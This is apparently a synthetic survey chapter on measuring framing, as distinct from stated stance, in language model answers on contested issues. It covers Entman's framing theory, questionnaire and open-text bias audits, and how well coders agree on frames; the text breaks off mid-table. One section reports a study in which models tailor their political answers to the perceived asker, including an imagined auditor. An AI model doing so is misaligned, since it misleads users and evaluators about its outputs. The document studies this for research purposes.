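# Measuring Framing Rather Than Stated Position in Language Model Answers on Contested Issues

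## What framing is and how it differs from taking a position

Framing means selecting and emphasising some aspects of an issue over others in a way that favours one interpretation of it. Communication scholars have studied framing in news coverage for decades. The idea also applies to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask them political questions and often get answers that take no side, but those answers still have to focus on some aspects of the issue.

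Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the United States should raise its minimum wage. Here are two invented answers.

> Economists disagree about this. A higher minimum wage raises labour costs, and some employers respond by hiring fewer people or cutting hours. Others pass the cost on to customers through higher prices. Small firms in low-cost regions have the least room to adjust. Supporters argue that low-paid workers deserve a bigger share. Much depends on the size of the increase and on local conditions.

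> People disagree about this. Some full-time workers on the minimum wage struggle to pay for rent and food, and supporters argue that nobody who works a full week should be poor. Low-paid workers have little power to bargain for more, even when their employers prosper. Opponents warn that some jobs would disappear. Much depends on what a society thinks it owes its lowest-paid workers.

Neither answer recommends anything, and each includes a sentence on the opposing view. But the first is mostly about jobs and prices, and the second is mostly about fairness to workers. Someone who read only the first could form quite a different idea of what the argument is about from someone who read only the second.

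### Entman's definition

Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, call the political communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing the most widely used in their field. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to select certain parts of reality, as the communicator perceives it, and make them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral evaluation or a recommended treatment. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Writers make a point more salient by where they place it, by repeating it, or by tying it to symbols their readers already know. The threat to jobs appears early and at length in the first invented answer, but takes up only seven words near the end of the second.

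The four things a frame can promote are its four functions, and the minimum wage answers perform them unevenly.

| Function | What it involves | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | What is happening, and at what cost or benefit | Employers may cut jobs and hours, and prices may rise | Some people work full time and stay poor |
| Causal interpretation | The forces that create the problem | A legal wage floor raises labour costs | Workers have little bargaining power |
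| Moral evaluation | A judgement of the agents and their effects | Almost none, apart from one remark credited to supporters | Nobody who works a full week should be poor |
| Treatment recommendation | A remedy and its justification | None outright, though the last sentence hints at a small or regional increase | None outright, though the last sentence makes the choice a matter of obligation |

The thin entries in the lower rows are normal, because a frame in a particular text need not perform all four functions. Entman adds that many sentences perform none of them.

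What an answer omits matters as much as what it includes. Neither invented answer mentions a wage subsidy, which would raise low incomes at the taxpayer's expense rather than the employer's, so a reader of either would probably not think of it. Entman's example is American news before the 1991 Gulf War. Journalists reported a real argument over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame because no one in the political elite was arguing for it.

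Entman also thought that reporters could follow every rule of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame. A story challenges that frame only if it makes a second interpretation equally salient, which a few scattered opposing facts do not do. The one sentence about the other side in each invented answer is a scattered fact in this sense. Entman criticised researchers who simply add up the positive and negative statements in a text, because the sum does not reflect which statements a reader is likely to notice.

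Entman also noted that salience depends on readers' existing beliefs as well as on the text, so a frame that researchers find in a text may not influence anyone. Scholars also disagree about where a frame is located. Druckman (2001) compared definitions, including one that concerns a decision-maker's own conception of a choice and another that concerns a story line that gives meaning to events. Entman listed four locations: the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. Coding a chatbot's answers gives evidence about the frame in the text.

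### Emphasis and equivalence framing

The two minimum wage answers are an example of emphasis framing because they stress different considerations about the same issue. Equivalence framing is narrower and means wording logically equivalent information in different ways, as when a surgeon cites a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate.

The classic demonstration of equivalence framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the participants, 72% chose the first. Another version described the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that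 nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22% chose the first programme.

Equivalence framing could present a minimum wage forecast as the loss of 2% of low-paid jobs or the survival of 98%. The encyclopedia entry *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) also counts a change of unit as equivalence framing. For someone on a 40-hour week, a rise of one dollar an hour equals 2,080 dollars a year, but the hourly figure sounds smaller.

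Emphasis framing can also shift opinion. Entman cites survey research from the AIDS epidemic in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Here, though, the two groups of respondents received different considerations rather than the same information in different words.

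That difference has caused a long dispute. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, argue that researchers should stop treating emphasis as framing and go back to equivalence. Their first reason is that experiments on emphasis don't separate the effect of presentation from the persuasiveness of the arguments. If one group reads about jobs and another about fairness, and their opinions then differ, the cause may be that one argument was better.

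Their second reason is that Entman's definition by salience blurs two mechanisms, accessibility and applicability. The existing theories of agenda-setting and priming both rely on accessibility, meaning how easily a thought comes to mind. In agenda-setting, heavy coverage of an issue makes people think it important. In priming, a recently activated idea becomes the standard by which people judge related matters. Framing proper, in their view, works through applicability, meaning that a presentation calls up a mental schema the reader already has, and fails if the reader has none that fits. Cacciatore and colleagues think Entman's definition is so loose that almost any difference between two messages could count as a difference in framing. They also criticize studies that run clustering software over text and label the resulting categories "frames" with little thought about whether those categories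 would affect an audience.

Defenders of emphasis framing answer that their critics would leave out most of what journalists do, because writers on public affairs rarely choose between two logically identical sentences. De Vreese (2005), in *News framing*, gives the example of oil drilling, which can be presented to citizens as a question of petrol prices, unemployment, the environment or dependence on foreign energy. None of these is a rewording of another. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, keep emphasis at the centre of frame analysis for the same reason. Researchers also mostly study emphasis frames in practice. A review that Brugman co-wrote found that they made up about nine in ten of the frames in political communication experiments. Even logically equivalent wordings can carry different information, since someone who says that two-thirds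 of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, may be revealing their own opinion of the policy.

The critics have the stronger argument about causes, because an experiment that varies the considerations cannot easily separate a framing effect from ordinary persuasion. Their objection is much weaker against a description of texts. Someone can count how often a model's answers concern jobs and how often they concern fairness without knowing which psychological mechanism would operate in a reader. Problems arise when that person also claims influence over readers, or when the "frames" are simply whatever a clustering program found. Cacciatore and colleagues propose a minimum that both camps can accept, which is to state each time which kind of framing is meant.

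### Generic and issue-specific frames

Emphasis frames vary in generality. An issue-specific frame belongs to one issue, such as the "innocence" frame in the American death penalty debate, which draws attention to wrongful convictions. A generic frame is a category meant to apply to any issue. One well-known set, by Semetko and Valkenburg, consists of conflict, human interest, attribution of responsibility, morality and economic consequences.

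De Vreese, who proposed this typology, writes that issue-specific frames capture detail but make results hard to compare across issues, and that critics have long been frustrated by scholars who invent a new set of frames for every study. Generic frames allow comparison but lose the detail. Boydstun and colleagues tried to get both with their Policy Frames Codebook, a set of written coding rules that nests issue-specific frames under general ones, such as "innocence" under fairness.

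Their definitions are broad enough that one generic label can cover quite different answers. The economic frame covers the costs, benefits or financial implications of an issue for an individual, a family, a community or the whole economy. The fairness frame covers how equally laws, punishments, rewards and resources apply to people. By these definitions, the first minimum wage answer is economic and the second is mostly about fairness. But the second also mentions rent and food, which are financial matters for an individual, so a careful coder could record an economic frame there too. An issue-specific pair such as "job losses" and "living wage" would distinguish the two answers, but it would not help compare them with answers about abortion.

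Another kind of generic frame concerns how a story is told. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic frames, which present an issue through a single case or event, from thematic frames, which place it in a wider context. In his study of American network television from 1981 to 1986, coverage of poverty, crime and unemployment was heavily episodic. According to Boydstun and colleagues' summary of the findings, people who saw stories about particular unemployed individuals were more likely to blame poverty on personal failings, while people who saw stories about national unemployment rates were more likely to blame government or other outside forces. A chatbot would be using an episodic frame if it opened its minimum wage answer with one cleaner's weekly budget, and a thematic frame if it opened with the share of workers on the minimum. Either answer could be about cost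 or fairness, so a study of episodic and thematic frames cannot replace a study of content.

### Stance, sentiment, topic and factual error

Stance is the position for or against a proposal that a text expresses. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of how language researchers use such terms, stresses that a stance always has a target, such as a person, a policy or a claim. Framing and stance can vary independently. *Communicating Climate Change* (Nisbet, 2009) warns against confusing a frame with a policy position, because the same frame can include arguments for, arguments against and neutral ones. American conservatives long opposed climate policy by pointing to its economic consequences, and environmentalists then used the same economic frame to promote green jobs. Likewise, an economic answer on the minimum wage could support an increase by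 pointing to the extra money that low-paid workers would spend in local shops.

Even so, Nisbet allows that one side may use a given frame more than the other, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. If a model's answers on the minimum wage are mostly economic, that alone does not show that they favor the employers' position. A researcher would have to check which economic considerations appear and who usually raises them.

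Sentiment is the positive, neutral or negative feeling in a text, and it can conflict with the text's stance. "It is a disgrace that people who work all week go hungry" is negative in tone but, in this debate, supports a raise. Daffara and colleagues note that a document full of negative expressions can take a positive position.

A text's topic is what it is about, and the two minimum wage answers have the same topic. Researchers have often looked for frames with topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. *Framing in the Presence of Supporting Data* (2024), a study of American economic news, argues that these word groups don't show how a text presents an issue. It similarly criticizes broad labels such as "economic". That label may help distinguish two articles about immigration, but every article about inflation is economic, so there it only identifies the topic.

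Framing also differs from factual error, since every sentence in both invented answers could be accurate. Nisbet distinguishes framing from false spin on these grounds and also claims that "there is no such thing as unframed information". If that is right, every answer a model gives has a frame, so finding one is not by itself a sign of bias. Showing bias requires a baseline, some other text or distribution to compare the answer with.

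Recent work on language models also uses "framing" in other senses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) locates framing in the user's prompt and measures the stance of the reply. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat different countries in matching conflict scenarios, cites Entman but defines framing bias as the use of loaded rather than neutral language. A model could do well on that measure by using neutral language and still discuss only one aspect of an issue, such as jobs.

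A test that scores stance, whether by questionnaire or by rating open text, would probably give the two minimum wage answers the same neutral mark. Models often write neutral text. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about 107 issues in that year's Swedish election, and on 77 of them most of the texts from OpenAI's GPT were neutral or ambivalent. Grok took a side more often, and on 50 issues most of its texts only supported the proposition as worded. A stance score would show little difference among GPT's texts on its 77 issues. Coding the considerations in those texts would also add little if they differ at random or follow the wording of each question. The open question is whether framing varies systematically between models or between users when the stated position does not.

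## What tests of stated position measure and what they leave out

Researchers usually test a language model for political bias by working out which side its answers take. Some give the model a questionnaire and add up its replies. Others ask for ordinary writing, such as an essay or a blog post, and rate each text on a scale from one side to the other. Both methods produce a stance score, and the score depends heavily on how the researcher asks.

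### Questionnaires

The most common questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz designed for people. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on the economy, religion, sex and other topics. The respondent chooses from strongly disagree, disagree, agree and strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

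To run the quiz on a model, a researcher puts one proposition in a prompt, lists the four options and usually tells the model to pick exactly one. The researcher then converts the answers into points. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave 2 points for strong agreement, 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement and −2 for strong disagreement, and reversed the sign for left-leaning propositions. A model that disagrees that "the rich are too highly taxed" scores −1, which counts as left. They also found that the quiz has 36 right-leaning propositions and 20 left-leaning ones, so a tendency to agree would move a model's score to the right.

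Opinion polls can also test a model's stated position, and they supply human answers for comparison. Törnberg and Schimmel used 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For each question, they measured how far a model's answers were from those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents, then counted how often the model was closer to the Democratic-leaning group.

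Instructing a model to pick an option removes answers that argue both sides, where a tilt in emphasis would be hardest to spot. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that 10 of 12 earlier studies with the Political Compass Test had forced a choice. When they left the instruction out, several models, including three of the four GPT versions they tried, never gave a valid answer. Of the 100 invalid answers they read, 63 presented arguments for both sides.

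Small changes in wording also shifted the results. GPT-3.5 came out much further left and more libertarian when told to "state" its opinion than when asked how it "perceives" the proposition. The gap was larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's 2020 chart. When Röttger and colleagues asked for open text instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions and a Mistral model on 23, and neither switched in the other direction on any.

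Those models are long out of date, and the study now matters mostly for its advice to test models in the way people use them, vary the wording and limit any claim to the setting tested. Some researchers moved to open text, but others kept the quiz. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons, while conceding that fixed choices miss open-ended reasoning. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also uses it but examines how stable the coordinates are. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) replaced quiz items with politicians' social media posts and still found limited consistency between prompting methods.

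### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that models were adjusting their answers to the person who seemed to be asking. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, a shorter Pew quiz and the Pew survey questions. With no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three tests. They then repeated both quizzes and the 500 most partisan survey questions with an added sentence about who was asking, and collected 30,990 responses in all. The table gives the results for the 500 survey questions.

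| Who the prompt said was asking | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of each model's figure for nobody in particular |

On Törnberg and Schimmel's distance measure, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far for a conservative asker as for a progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models take an unnamed asker for a researcher who expects liberal answers, so a sentence identifying the asker as progressive adds little. When asked which option the unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. When asked to describe the asker, they described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

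A stated identity clearly changes the score, but the evidence that an imagined auditor produces the original left lean is weaker. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's report of what someone wants to hear may not reveal why it answers as it does, and that models may partly treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction about what to write. One of their own checks also fits the auditor explanation poorly. When they told the models that the asker was a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, the answers shifted by at most 0.035 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the left lean were mostly a response to an imagined auditor, these askers should have reduced it more.

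### Rating open text

Open-text tests start from requests that people actually make. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) took 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", from logs of chatbot conversations. They worded each issue in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every issue, version and template gives 2.49 million prompts. They tested ten models on a subset that used 1,000 of the templates.

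Another language model, known as an LLM judge, then read each reply and gave it one of six labels.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, only pro | Highlights only the positive aspects of the issue |
| 2, mostly pro | Overwhelmingly positive, with a small mention of the other side |
| 3, neutral or ambivalent | Takes neither side, or is ambivalent |
| 4, mostly con | Overwhelmingly negative, with a small mention of the other side |
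| 5, only con | Highlights only the negative aspects |
| Refusal | Does not carry out the request |

People can apply these labels consistently. For IssueBench, two annotators who had helped write its labelling guidelines labelled 500 replies and disagreed on 14. This gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their involvement in the guidelines probably raised the figure. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, used the same labels with other trained annotators and got 0.77 for English texts and 0.76 for Chinese ones. The IssueBench judge scored 0.77 out of 1 on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight. Most of its errors were between "only" and "mostly", and it almost never confused pro with con.

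The main result was that models take sides without being told to. Given neutral prompts, every model had a usual stance, meaning that most of its replies got the same label, on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. Its usual stance was neutral on 69 of those and for or against on the other 111. It rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion but consistently supported gender-inclusive language, which also divides Americans. When prompts asked for a positive or negative text, the models usually wrote one, but they often added a hedge that the user had not requested.

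Röttger and colleagues also compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models were on average 0.27 away from Democratic voters and 0.77 from Republican voters. The 20 issues are not necessarily typical of American politics, and visitors to the site chose to take part.

Answer length also affects what these tests can measure. To compare open answers with multiple-choice ones, *Framing the Narrative* has three judges rate each open answer on a similar five-point scale and takes the median. It limits each answer to 50 words, which leaves little room for differences of emphasis.

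### Neutral prompts and average scores

A template works only if the name of the issue fits into a slot, and the phrase in the slot may already favour one side. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templated prompts with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written from real examples. The prompts covered six topics and asked for writing help, information or opinions. Three LLM judges labelled the replies from 1 to 5, and subtracting 3 from the average gives a lean between −2 and +2.

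GPT 5.4 mini's measured lean differed between the two sets of prompts. When it answered neutral requests for information about climate change, it leaned towards urgent action by 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with model-written prompts. Chalkidis argues that the phrase used in the templates, "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", presupposes a serious problem. Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and request, replies averaged 0.48 points from the middle with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts.

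This gap does not prove that the smaller figure is right, since model-written prompts might draw out unusually balanced replies. But human annotators also had more trouble identifying the intended stance from the templates, which supports the view that the phrases favor one side. The study covers only two models, and Chalkidis did not check the judges' stance labels against human ones.

Chalkidis raises a more basic problem with averages, which is that a lean of zero can mean either that every answer was balanced or that one-sided answers cancelled each other out. Ten neutral essays average zero, but so do five wholly in favour and five wholly against, even though no reader of the second set gets a balanced essay.

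In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the study of the 2026 Swedish election, Grok wrote 74 texts about introducing a third legal gender. Of these, 11 were only in favour, 1 was mostly in favour, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly against and 20 were only against. On a scale where +2 is full support and −2 is full opposition, the average is −0.46, which suggests mild opposition even though 31 of the texts argued only for or only against the change. Publishing the whole distribution solves this problem, but the neutral label still covers, as Chalkidis mentions, texts that present both sides, texts that decline to commit and texts that are truly ambivalent.

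### What open-text ratings can find

Despite these weaknesses, open-text ratings can show large differences when the prompts match. Lim and Röttger had four models write about 60 issues concerning the United States or China, with 36,000 prompts per model in English and Chinese. On the Chinese issues, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's texts were exclusively positive for English prompts and 30.2% for Chinese prompts. For Llama-3.3, an American model, the share rose from 7.0% to 16.7%.

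American models also wrote more negatively about China, and Chinese models more negatively about the United States. Averaged over all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the model's country of origin. Testing these models only in English would miss much of their support for Chinese positions.

The Swedish study found that Grok differed from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. Grok averaged +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Grok was also more opposed than the others to a third legal gender and more supportive of repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Those two proposals are politically opposed, so a general tendency to agree with proposals cannot explain both results.

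Absolute positions are harder to trust. No model produced mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues in the neutral condition. One likely reason is that the "neutral" prompts were not quite neutral. The study's own example, a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", invites support. The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human check on the judge's labels was also unfinished at publication.

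### What a stance score discards

An open-text rating reduces an answer to one of six labels, so it discards any differences between answers with the same label. In Lim and Röttger's study, between 43% and 67% of each model's texts received the neutral label, in both languages and on both sets of issues, so the results don't show how those texts differed from one another.

The labels capture some emphasis, because they depend on how much a text highlights good or bad aspects. The first minimum wage answer, with several sentences on costs and one for supporters, might count as mostly con under a strict reading. But the label would record only that direction, not the answer's focus on jobs and prices.

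A score for stated position leaves out just as much information when a model openly takes a side. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* notes that a text in favour of harsher penalties may stress victims, public order, state authority or inequality. Two models could get the same score even if one always wrote about victims and the other always wrote about public order. The score also leaves out the causes and remedies a text proposes, its choice of words, and any consideration omitted for both sides.

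Some researchers add labels to recover part of this. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the judge gives a stance score and also flags four faults:

- treating one position as the only defensible one
- using loaded contrasts or uneven hedging
- leaving out one side's facts or arguments
- making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence

These flags show how an answer favours a side. An answer that gave both sides equal space but discussed the issue only in terms of money would probably trigger none of them.

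A stance score is still the better tool for finding open advocacy. Researchers can use it to compare hundreds of thousands of texts across models and languages, and to compare models with voters and parties that have taken positions on the same proposals. Studies of framing also need stance scores. If a model writes about fairness more often only because it supports a higher minimum wage more often, coding its frames adds little to the stance score. Comparing frames among answers with the same stance label would show whether framing differs independently of stance.

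## How human coders identify frames and how well they agree

To compare the frames of answers that share a stance, researchers must first decide which frames each answer contains. Media researchers do this through content analysis, in which trained coders read each text and assign codes using written rules. The codes are useful only if another trained coder, working alone with the same rules, would mostly choose the same ones, and coders have found it hard to reach that level of agreement on frames.

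### From codebook to coded texts

Researchers first have to decide where their list of frames will come from. *Framing European Politics* (Semetko and Valkenburg, 2000) describes two approaches. In an inductive study, researchers build the list as they read the texts. This can reveal frames that nobody expected, but it is slow, often covers few texts and is hard for others to repeat. In a deductive study, researchers take the frames from earlier research. Other teams can repeat the study on large samples, but it may miss any frame that isn't on the list.

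The researchers then write a codebook that defines each frame and gives examples. Coders practise on a small sample and compare their codes, and the researchers rewrite the definitions that caused trouble. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, describe a common sequence: a pilot test during training and a final test before the main coding, with coders working independently on a representative set of texts. They add that some methodologists object to researchers doing the coding themselves, because this weakens the claim that outsiders could apply the rules.

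The rules can change a good deal during coding. Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, had seven coders look for rhetorical uses of time, such as urgency and nostalgia, in English and German articles. After weekly meetings to discuss the coders' disagreements, the team folded two categories into a third. These meetings also led the team to stop coding quoted speech, because coders disagreed about whether the persuasion came from the journalist or the person quoted.

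Having two people code every text takes a lot of work, so some teams double-code a sample and then divide up the rest. When coders disagreed, Boydstun and colleagues kept the majority's code if there was a majority, and planned to send the remaining cases to a more experienced "master" coder. Other teams ask the coders to discuss the text until they agree. An agreement score calculated after such a discussion is weak evidence that the codebook is reliable, because one coder may have given in to the other.

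### The Policy Frames Codebook and the five news frames

Boydstun and colleagues began the Policy Frames Codebook by brainstorming categories that might fit any policy issue. They tested them on newspaper and television stories, blog posts and tweets, and revised them after each trial and again after comments from colleagues. The resulting codebook has fourteen categories, which they call dimensions, plus "other". The examples below are invented.

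| Dimension | What it covers | Example from a minimum wage debate |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Costs, benefits and other financial implications | Higher wages push up prices |
| Capacity and resources | Whether there are enough people, money, space or working systems | The state has too few wage inspectors |
| Morality | Religious or ethical duty | Employers have a duty to pay a living wage |
| Fairness and equality | How laws, rewards and resources are distributed | Cleaners earn too little compared with managers |
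| Constitutionality and jurisprudence | Constitutional rights, court rulings and the limits of government authority | A court rules on who may set wages |
| Policy prescription and evaluation | Proposed policies and whether policies work | A tax credit might work better |
| Law and order, crime and justice | Enforcement, law-breaking and punishment | Employers who underpay face fines |
| Security and defence | Protecting a person, group or nation from threats | Low pay drives guards out of airport security |
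| Health and safety | Illness, health care and physical safety | Low-paid workers put off seeing a doctor |
| Quality of life | Effects on happiness, daily routines and community life | A second job leaves no evenings at home |
| Cultural identity | The norms, values and customs of a group | Tipping is an American custom |
| Public opinion | General attitudes, polls and demographics | Most voters want an increase |
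| Political | Elections, lobbying, parties and deal-making | Party leaders trade votes on the bill |
| External regulation and reputation | Relations with other countries, or between states or groups | A neighbouring state has a higher minimum |
| Other | Anything else | |

A coder marks every dimension that a text evokes, highlights the passages that evoke it, and chooses one primary frame. A story mainly about the economic effects of immigration that also discusses immigrants' quality of life and cultural assimilation would get three codes, with economic as the primary frame. Coders record tone separately. For immigration, they judge whether immigrants' advocates would be pleased or upset to see the article.

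In the first sample that Boydstun and colleagues coded, no more than 1.5% of stories on any issue had "other" as their primary frame, so their fourteen named categories cover nearly everything in American news on those issues. Categories this broad can fairly easily cover most stories, and high coverage does not show that two coders would pick the same category. For example, coders could label a sentence about low-paid workers who cannot afford a doctor as health, economic, fairness or quality of life.

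Semetko and Valkenburg tried to simplify the coder's job by measuring five generic frames, such as conflict and morality, with 20 yes-or-no questions about each story. One human interest question was whether the story put a "human face" on the issue, and one economic question was whether it mentioned financial losses or gains. A story's score for a frame is the share of that frame's questions answered yes.

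The researchers applied the questions to Dutch newspaper and television news from the weeks around the June 1997 European Union summit in Amsterdam. A factor analysis, which looks for questions whose answers tend to go together, produced the five expected groups, and the researchers left two poorly fitting questions out of the scores. In a test on 100 stories, coders agreed 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the question.

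### Coding the parts of a frame

Narrow questions are one response to a problem that *The Content Analysis of Media Frames* (Matthes and Kohring, 2008) describes across framing research. A whole frame is abstract, and many studies don't explain what a text must contain to count as an example of it. Matthes and Kohring quote one study in which a frame "emerged from the analysis". They warn that researchers may identify their own frames rather than the media's, and that coders who have learned a list of frames will tend to fit new articles to it.

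Their solution is to code the four functions in Entman's definition separately and use software to find the combinations. In their test, coders had recorded each article's topic and main actor (problem definition), who was responsible for benefits and risks (causal interpretation), what kinds of benefit and risk it mentioned (moral evaluation), and whether its judgment of biotechnology was positive or negative (treatment recommendation). A cluster analysis then grouped articles with similar codes, and the researchers interpreted each group as a frame. The coders never had to name a frame, which should reduce the influence of their expectations.

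The test used 1,000 *New York Times* articles on biotechnology, 100 from each year between 1992 and 2001. Articles from the first five years formed three clusters. The largest, with 38% of the articles, was about economic prospects and mostly credited business with the benefits. Articles from the later years formed six, including a new and more negative one about genetically modified food, and the economic cluster's share fell to 11%. All three early clusters reappeared in the later articles, which suggests they were not accidents of one sample.

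Matthes and Kohring argue that separate elements are easier to code reliably than whole frames. This is plausible, but they did not have anyone code whole frames in the same articles, so the size of the gain is unknown. Their average agreement of 0.80 for the American coverage comes from two coders and ten articles. Researchers using the method also have to choose the number of clusters and interpret them.

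The articles came from an older project that had not coded recommended remedies, so Matthes and Kohring substituted positive and negative judgements of biotechnology. This is a more serious difficulty for comparing framing with stance, because these judgements are close to stance and including them makes the resulting "frames" likely to differ in stance. Someone applying the method to model answers could leave the judgements out of the clustering and then check whether the clusters still line up with stance scores.

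### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of coding decisions on which coders match. It is easy to understand but too generous, because two people who tossed coins to decide whether a frame was present would agree on about half the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is what chance would produce, given how often each coder uses each code. Suppose two coders look for a fairness frame in 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. If each coder finds the frame in 50 answers, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

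Now suppose each coder finds the frame in only 10 of the 100 answers. They would agree by chance on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 of the answers, mostly by both marking the frame as absent. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, although the coders still agree on 90 answers.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from all the coders' codes pooled together. It can handle more than two coders, missing codes and ordered scales. For two coders and a yes-or-no code, it is usually close to kappa.

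The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at one half, regardless of how often the coders used each code. For a yes-or-no code, it equals 2 × observed agreement − 1, which is 0.80 in both examples. The table adds a third case, in which one coder finds the frame in 10 answers and the other never finds it.

| | Each finds it in 50 | Each finds it in 10 | One finds it in 10, the other in none |
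|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the frame | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither finds it | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The low kappa in the second case reflects a real problem, although critics call kappa too harsh on rare codes and Lombard and colleagues report a general view that chance-corrected scores are too conservative. At least one coder found the frame in 15 answers, but both found it in only 5 of those, which is a concern for anyone who wants to know which answers contain a fairness frame. This disagreement is hard to see from PABAK, which is high in the third case even though the two coders never agreed that the frame was present.

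In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage*, Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues (2026) chose PABAK to measure agreement on frames in news about the war in Ukraine because most of their nine frames were absent from most articles. Two experts coded about 200 articles. For the public opinion frame, they agreed on 93.4% of the articles (PABAK 0.87), and for the politics frame, they agreed on 74.1% (PABAK 0.48). The PABAK scores are the same percentages on another scale. On average, the coders agreed that a given frame was absent from about 66% of the articles, so much of their agreement was about absence.

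The same caution applies to the 92% to 100% agreement that Semetko and Valkenburg reported. Their morality frame was rare, with an average score of 0.02. Two coders who each answered yes to a random 2% of stories would agree about 96% of the time.

No fixed threshold separates good scores from bad. Lombard and colleagues cite a review of rules of thumb in which everyone accepts 0.90 and 0.80 is enough for most purposes. Researchers often accept 0.70 in exploratory work, and they tend to be more lenient with kappa. An average across frames can hide a frame on which coders barely agree, so the most informative report gives kappa or alpha for each frame, along with how often each coder used that frame.

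### The Media Frames Corpus

The best-known large-scale attempt to code frames is *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015), which applied the Policy Frames Codebook to thousands of American newspaper articles. The 19 coders were undergraduates, 8 of whom worked on more than one of the project's three stages. Each coder received about 100 articles per round, and the team changed which coders shared the same articles between rounds.

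In the first stage, the students got little feedback on how well they agreed. In the second, they got that feedback and met weekly to discuss dimensions they often confused. In the third, they also saw agreement figures for each dimension, and any two who chose different primary frames met to try to settle on one.

Card and colleagues measured agreement on the primary frame with Krippendorff's alpha in every round, and it varied by issue and stage. Same-sex marriage was the hardest issue. On the same immigration articles, agreement was significantly higher in stage 3 than in stage 1, although only one coder had worked on both stages. This suggests that training and clearer guidelines help, but it was not a controlled experiment. Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizability of Media Frames* that agreement never exceeded 0.70.

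The coders agreed much less about which passages conveyed a frame. Card and colleagues measured this agreement with a version of alpha that compares highlighted passages and squares the length of any part that only one coder marked.

| Stage and issue | Articles | Average coders per article | Alpha for highlighted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, immigration | 4,113 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| 1, smoking | 4,077 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
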